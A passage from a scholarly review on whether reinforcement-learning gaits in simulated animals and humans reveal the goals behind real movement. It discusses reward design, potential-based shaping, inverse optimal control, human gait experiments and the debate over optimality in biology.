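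This reply is convincing for penalties on foot force or on bending a joint past its range. These penalties measure things that would harm an animal, and many different gaits can keep them low. The reply is also fairly convincing for smoothness, since muscles take time to build up and release force, although a penalty on changes in a motor's target angle is only a rough substitute for that limit. For foot clearance, it depends on how the term is defined. Tripping is a real hazard, and Fu and colleagues included it by training on uneven ground, whereas a fixed target height for the foot prescribes one way to avoid it.

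The reply fails for reward terms that specify a gait or favor movement resembling a recording. Having its diagonal feet out of step harms a horse only through effects on energy, balance or force, which the designer could have measured directly. Symmetry terms are a borderline case, because lopsided movement often wastes effort, but a gallop is asymmetric and useful.

Even a penalty with a physical basis can carry information about how animals move through its weight. If designers increase a penalty on foot force until the robot walks like a person, the final weight partly reflects how people walk. They can avoid this by basing the weight on something else, such as the force the robot's gearboxes can withstand, or by setting it on one task and keeping it unchanged for the next. The stumble and foot-height terms in *Learning to Walk in Costume* have this kind of justification because they protect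 the hardware whether or not the result looks human.

### Where animal and human information entered

Most of the main studies use some information about animals or people, but in different places. The table lists the studies roughly in order of how much they prescribe.

| Study | Where the information entered | What it was | What the learner still had to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, four-legged gaits | No direct route in the reward | Only speed, stability and power counted | Footfalls at each of three set speeds |
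| Li and colleagues, flocking | Limits | Each animal saw six neighbours, a number from a field study of birds | Whether to group and align |
| Mandralis and colleagues, fish escape | Limits | Maximum bend from zebrafish, and a formula for fish-like body curves | When to bend, swim and coast |
| Flato and colleagues, soaring | Surroundings | Thermals fitted to the climbs of wild vultures | How to circle and follow the thermal |
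| Fei and colleagues, hummingbird robot | Terms | Start and end of a real bird's escape | The route between them |
| Schumacher and colleagues, walking | Terms, weights and choice of run | A term for using few muscles, weights checked against human gait, and the best match from ten seeds | Joint movements and muscle timing |
| Milosevic and colleagues, walking | Limits | Values chosen for the most human-like gait | Joint movements and muscle timing |
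| Zhou and colleagues, walking | Controller | A fixed set of human-like reflexes | Adjustments to four reflex settings |
| Shafiee and colleagues, flat ground | Imposed gaits | A walk and a trot, driven by a model of spinal rhythm | Stride frequency and length |
| Shafiee and colleagues, gaps | Controller | The same rhythm model, with the legs uncoupled | Coordination of the legs |
| Bellegarda and Ijspeert, terrain | Imposed gaits | Eleven footfall patterns | How to perform each one, and when to use it |
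| Stasica and colleagues, bridge | Terms | A named trot, pace, bound or pronk in four of the six gait settings | Joint movements, and footfalls when no gait was named |
| Wu and colleagues, five gaits | Terms | Hand-written joint paths, plus human recordings for three gaits | Balance and corrections to the paths |
| Escontrela and colleagues, robot dog | Terms | 4.5 seconds of a German shepherd | Which recorded gait to use at each speed |
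| Peng and colleagues, *AMP* | Terms | A collection of clips, in no set order | Which clips to resemble, and when |
| Peng and colleagues, *DeepMimic* | Terms and starting postures | A complete clip, followed pose by pose | Forces, balance and changes needed for the task |

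## Whether a movement reveals the goal behind it

Even when the reward contains no information about animals, a simulated body that learns to move like an animal does not directly reveal the animal's goal. The usual argument is that a reward for saving energy makes a simulated body trot, horses also trot, and so horses trot to save energy. This conclusion depends on three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that other plausible rewards would not have made the same body trot, that a horse's trot is the best movement for some goal, and that the horse pursues that goal.

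### Many rewards have the same best movement

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy the best one. For a reward that depends only on the current state, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition. The policy is optimal if, in every state s, its action a₁ satisfies

Σ P(s′|s,a₁)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

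for every other action a. Here P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the policy can expect from there. No other action may lead, on average, to a better next state.

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because both sides are then zero, so any movement is optimal for an animal with no goal. V is a sum of rewards, so a policy that is best for each of two rewards is also best for any positively weighted combination of them.

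If a trot uses the least energy and also gives the steadiest strides at some speed, it is the best gait at that speed for an animal that values only saving energy, only steadiness, or any blend of the two. A match between the predicted and observed gait at that speed therefore doesn't show how much the animal values each. This is partly why rival explanations of gait change are hard to tell apart.

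### A reward term that changes nothing

Some rewards look very different but always favour the same movement. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add the following term to any reward without changing the best policy:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns each state a number, which the designer can choose freely, and γ is the discount factor. Apart from rescaling, this is the only kind of change to the reward that is safe in every environment.

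A made-up example shows how potential-based reward shaping works. A fish can be straight, curled or away, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The original reward is for distance. The fish earns 5 if it swims off at once. If it curls first, it earns nothing for curling but can then push off and earn 10. The potential is 10 when the fish is curled and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Reward for distance | Added term | New reward |
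|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to away | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Straight to curled | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Curled to away | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Staying curled | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

Under the original reward, curling and then pushing off is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the new one, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Under both, swimming off at once is worth 5 and staying curled forever is worth 0. The fish therefore escapes in the same way, even though the new reward is given for curling up and not for pushing off. Someone who only watched the fish could not tell whether its goal was to gain distance or to curl up.

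The totals agree because the added terms cancel. Each state's potential is added when the fish enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so over a whole movement only −Φ of the starting state remains. The totals for all movements from the same start shift by this same amount, so the ranking of those movements doesn't change.

The two rewards lead to different behavior when the discount factor is lower. At γ = 0.4, curling and pushing off is worth only 4 under the distance reward, so the fish should swim off at once for 5. Under the curling reward, curling and pushing off is still worth 9, so the fish should still curl first. A lower discount factor could represent a predator so close that the fish may not survive to the next step. Telling the two rewards apart therefore requires observing escapes from threats at different distances, as does testing whether larvae value urgency as well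 as distance.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) generalise this remedy. They show that even perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward. However, if the agent chooses slightly at random, with probabilities that depend on how much better one action is than another, observers can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains why combining several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

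The result about environments applies to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Changing the body or ground cannot reveal a potential-based term that also depends on the next state, like the one in the table, because the term cancels however the body moves. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since the best movement in every body is the same with or without the term. Changing the body or ground is useful for separating rewards that happened to favor the same movement in one setting, such as rewards for saving energy and for keeping steady.

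*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested potential-based reward terms on a running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has used simpler terms without the guarantee. A simpler term, such as a bonus for lifting the feet, can change which gait is best as well as make a gait easier to learn. Even a potential-based term can change which local optimum a learner reaches, because the guarantee covers only the best policy.

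### Working backwards from a movement to a cost

Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning start with a recorded movement and estimate the cost or reward that it optimises. The researcher lists candidate costs φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as energy or jerkiness, and looks for weights that make the recorded movement the one with the lowest

C = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

In the most direct method, a computer guesses the weights, finds the best movement for them, compares it with the recording and adjusts the weights. This is slow because every guess requires solving a complete movement problem. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods instead compare the recording with a set of alternative movements and choose weights that maximise

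P = e^(−C\*)/(e^(−C\*) + Σe^(−Cᵢ)),

where C\* is the cost of the recorded movement and Cᵢ the cost of each alternative. If the recording costs 1 and a single alternative costs 3, P is 0.88.

Both methods assume that the movement is optimal, or nearly so, for some mixture of the listed costs. They return weights even if the person was not minimising anything, and they cannot identify a cost that is missing from the list. *The reserve of joint torque determines movement coordination*, a study of reaching, notes that researchers have not agreed on which costs to include.

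Research on arm movements shows how much the answer can depend on the method. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret and colleagues (2011) inferred a mixture of five cost terms for their most typical participant. Energy made up 58 per cent of the total cost and joint acceleration 28 per cent, while torque and changes in torque had weights of exactly zero.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed Berret's recordings of 15 people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures. They used seven candidate terms and let their weights change during the movement, as Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) had done for standing jumps in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*. This time joint acceleration dominated, and changes in torque contributed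 less.

Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted one set of changing weights to all 15 people and argue that its accuracy supports a single principle behind such movements. They report an average joint-angle error of 11.2 degrees, compared with 15.4 for fixed weights chosen separately for each person. But the summary row containing the 11.2 is identical to the summary row for a different analysis. Averaging their results for the five postures gives about 12.5, which makes the improvement about 20 per cent instead of the reported 28.

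Some of the fit may also come from the method's flexibility. It can use 350 weights, seven for each of 50 time windows, while a movement recorded at 100 moments contains only 200 joint angles. Fitting 75 movements at once makes this less of a problem, but the same 15 people supplied the data for both fitting and testing. A new task would be a better test of whether the weights describe a goal.

### What inverse methods recover from walking

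In *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait*, Bečanović, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) took the joint torques during walking as given and asked which objective function best explained how the muscles shared the force needed to produce them. Their data came from two men with right-sided weakness after a stroke, who walked on a treadmill at about 0.5 m/s. A model driven by the electrical activity of the men's muscles estimated the forces in about 35 muscles per leg.

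Of 15 candidate costs, seven had zero weight for both legs of both men, and five others, including metabolic energy, never exceeded 0.1. Only the remaining three mattered much, and their weights differed between legs. In the healthier leg, the largest weight was on the activity of the single most active muscle for one man (0.94) and on a root-mean-square average of muscle activity for the other (0.47). In the weaker leg, the largest weight was on muscle power for both men (0.56 and 0.90).

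Three different descriptions of the first man's "goal" fitted his healthier leg almost equally well. His own best mixture had an average error of 178 newtons, compared with 184 for the other man's quite different mixture and 187 for minimising average muscle activity alone. The weaker legs differed more. When Bečanović and colleagues applied the second man's mixture to the first man's weaker leg, the error was 283 newtons, compared with 213 for the leg's own mixture.

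The weight on muscle power may not represent a goal. Muscle power was the only candidate that explicitly included how fast muscles shorten or lengthen, and Bečanović and colleagues suggest that it captures spasticity, a stiffness that grows when a muscle stretches quickly. An inverse method can represent such an impairment as a preference, because it can explain a movement only in terms of the candidates it is given.

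Errors in a simulated body can also produce false preferences. Afschrift and colleagues doubt that walking at 1.3 m/s, the only speed used to tune their simulations, provides enough information to identify the cost weights, especially since the costs tend to rise and fall together. They also point out that no experimental evidence supports squaring metabolic power or penalising joint acceleration. These terms may be needed only to compensate for errors in the simulated muscles or skeleton.

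### Changing what it costs to walk

A more direct approach is to change how much energy a living person needs for a movement and see whether the movement changes. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) did this in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, using a motorised brace that resisted knee movement. The resistance increased with step rate in one condition, so that slower stepping took less energy, and decreased with step rate in the other, so that faster stepping did.

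People walked on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s, taking about 1.8 steps per second. For the first 12 minutes with the resistance on, they kept their usual step rate even though a small change would have saved energy. The researchers then had them try fast and slow steps for 15 minutes, partly in time with a metronome. Afterwards, their preferred step rate was 5.7 per cent lower when slower stepping used less energy and 6.9 per cent higher when faster stepping used less. These changes cut their energy use by 8.1 and 4.0 per cent respectively, compared with their original step rate.

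Selinger and colleagues had set the brace's resistance so that the step rate that used the least energy was not the one with the least resistance. When a metronome held people at a low-resistance rate and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a rate with more resistance and lower energy use. This counts against the idea that they were just avoiding the push of the brace. They also adjusted faster than the body's known sensors of energy use can respond, so they had apparently learned to predict which rate would use the least energy.

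This is good evidence that something closely related to energy affects how people walk, and that it can do so within an hour, not only over generations. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every other goal. One obvious alternative is reducing muscle effort, because working against a brace takes more muscle activity as well as more energy.

*Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking* (McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues, 2022) separated energy use from muscle strain. Ten people compared walking in a crouch, under a virtual ceiling set at 93 per cent of their height, with walking on each of five slopes from 0 to 24 per cent. For each slope, they had three minutes to try both before choosing one to continue for five minutes. People used some extra energy climbing a slope to avoid the muscle strain of crouching.

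People saved energy only when this did not put more load on their muscles. McDonald and colleagues measured seven muscles in one leg and had usable data from eight people, so the result doesn't identify an exact formula for effort. But it shows that a reward for saving energy could reproduce the step rates in the brace experiment without matching what people prefer.

### Habits that outlast their usefulness

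In other experiments, people did not adapt at all. In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal* (de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012), volunteers moved a cursor to 16 targets by pushing with one wrist. A computer controlled the cursor using the electrical activity of five wrist muscles, so the researchers could change what each muscle appeared to do.

The researchers first disconnected one muscle from the cursor for six people. Anyone minimising effort should have stopped using it. Instead, its activity rose to 2.9 times the original level and stayed there for 768 attempts, about an hour and a half. People reached the targets by pushing harder and in a different direction, using the muscle pattern that normally produced such a push. In another test, they made one muscle's effect on the cursor unusually erratic. People kept using that muscle as much as before, although doing so made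 them less accurate.

A disconnected muscle still feels normal, which might have misled the nervous system. de Rugy and colleagues therefore temporarily damaged a real wrist muscle by stretching it while electrical stimulation made it contract. Its force fell by an estimated 15 to 72 per cent. A model that minimised squared muscle activity predicted that people would use the muscle 1.17 times as much as before, but they used it 1.80 times as much. This fits a habitual pattern scaled up to compensate for the lost force.

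In the last experiment, the cursor responded as if the forearm were turned the other way. The five people tested could produce a suitable muscle pattern, because they used one whenever their forearm was turned that way. But their muscle activity stayed closer to the pattern for the forearm's actual position.

The wrist and walking results may be compatible. Step rate is a single quantity that people can change deliberately, whereas few people can relax one wrist muscle on purpose. The walkers also adapted only after the researchers made them try other step rates. Nobody led the wrist group through better muscle patterns, so they may never have discovered them.

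A past goal may also have shaped a habit. If a designer trains a policy to save energy, freezes it and then weakens one motor, the policy will keep using that motor in the old way. Its behaviour is no longer optimal, but the energy reward still shaped it. The wrist experiments are therefore strong evidence against constant re-optimisation of individual muscles, but weaker evidence about which goals originally shaped the habits.

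Loeb (2021), in *Learning to Use Muscles*, proposes that people build such habits by trial and error from infancy and keep those that are good enough. On this view, a simulated walker that minimises effort perfectly could move less like a person than one that stops learning early. *Neuromuscular control*, a review of the field, reports that people reduce muscle activity and energy use as they learn new tasks, but that simulations that minimise effort regularly predict too little simultaneous activity in opposing muscles.

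### The dispute over optimality in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about whether to assume that a trait is the best solution to anything. The classic attack on that assumption is a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form wherever a dome rests on arches. Those in St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for the mosaics.

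Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of dividing an animal into separate traits and inventing a purpose for each. They complained that if one purpose failed to fit the evidence, the biologist proposed another, and explained any remaining imperfection as a compromise between competing demands. They wanted biologists to take other causes seriously, including chance, inherited body plans and side effects of growth. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny arms for something, but this does not show that selection made them small for that use. The arms might have shrunk as a side effect of changes in the head and hind legs.

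Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to this kind of criticism in a 1990 article, "Optimality theory in evolutionary biology". They argued that an optimality model assumes, rather than tests, that selection has favoured the best available option. The model tests more specific ideas about what the options are, what limits them and how each affects survival and reproduction. If its prediction fails, at least one of those ideas is wrong.

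A reinforcement learning study has the same parts. The reward stands for the benefit, the body and surroundings set the limits, and the controller determines the options. For instance, when the formula for a simulated fish's body curves ruled out gliding, the search could not reveal that gliding would help.

Parker and Maynard Smith's defence is convincing for a model that makes a risky prediction. It is less convincing when researchers adjust the reward until the movement looks right and then treat the final reward as a discovery. Gould and Lewontin objected to something close to this, and inverse methods automate the adjustment. De Rugy and colleagues likewise argue that, in experiments on people, researchers cannot infer the cost function from a set of data and then use the same data to show that the behaviour is optimal.

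The dispute also affects what it means for an animal to "pursue" a goal. Selinger and colleagues distinguish between optimisation over evolution, over a lifetime of practice and during a single walk. A newborn foal's gait could be economical because wasteful gaits left fewer descendants, even if nothing in the foal's nervous system measures energy use. A simulated learner penalised for using energy at every step then models that selection rather than the foal's motives.

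### Tests that can tell goals apart

A gait that fits one goal is weak evidence for that goal if a rival goal would probably produce the same gait. Suppose a researcher considers an energy goal and a stability goal equally likely, and that an energy reward would produce the observed gait with probability 0.9 and a stability reward with probability 0.8. Seeing the gait raises the probability of the energy goal only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the stability reward would produce the gait with probability 0.1 instead, seeing it raises the probability of the energy goal to 90 per cent. Researchers should therefore look for conditions in which the two rewards would produce different gaits, even if ordinary walking is easier to record.

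*Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* compares goals over a short walk that begins and ends at a standstill, because on a long walk several goals predict much the same steady speed. Over a short distance, a walker who keeps to the most economical steady speed should reach it almost at once and hold it. The speed of a walker who accelerates evenly should rise and fall in straight lines when plotted against time, while that of a walker who minimises energy plus a penalty for time should follow a smooth curve, as people's speed does. All three predictions came from one simple model with pendulum-like legs and covered the same duration, so the differences between them come from the goals rather than the body.

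Changing the terrain can also reveal that a simulated walker has the wrong goal. In *Predictive Simulation Generates Human Adaptations during Loaded and Inclined Walking*, the simulated walker bent its hips and knees more on steep slopes, as people do. On a 10-degree slope, however, it took shorter, more frequent strides, unlike people in an earlier experiment. One proposed explanation is that people have a preferred stride on slopes even when it isn't the most economical. But the simulated walker was moving at 1.45 m/s and the people at 0.8 to 1.2 m/s, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison at equal speeds before attributing the difference to the goal.

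The designer of a reward is unlikely to have tuned it for a body changed by injury or disease. *Muscle weakness but also contractures contribute to the progressive gait pathology* takes an existing cost function, chosen because it agreed with measured gait, and applies it to simulated children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. If the simulated gait changes as real children's gaits do, the result supports both the cost function and the account of the disease. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the real children might have changed their goals, for example to avoid pain or falls.

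In any test of this kind, a wrong prediction can come from the reward, the simulated body or a search that stopped too soon. Training with several rewards in the same body, using the same algorithm and many seeds, helps because errors in the body and the search then affect the results for every reward. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a faulty muscle model may distort the results for an energy reward more than those for a stability reward.

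The knee-brace experiment would make a good test for muscle-driven learners. Researchers could train one group of policies to save energy, another to limit muscle effort and a third to stay steady, using ordinary walking to set all the reward weights. They could then add the two kinds of resistance, let the policies keep learning and compare the changes in step rate with the 5.7 per cent decrease and 6.9 per cent increase in people. They could repeat the crouching experiment with the same weights. A reward that passed both tests would have predicted a change in how people walk and a choice between two ways of walking, though neither result was used to design it.
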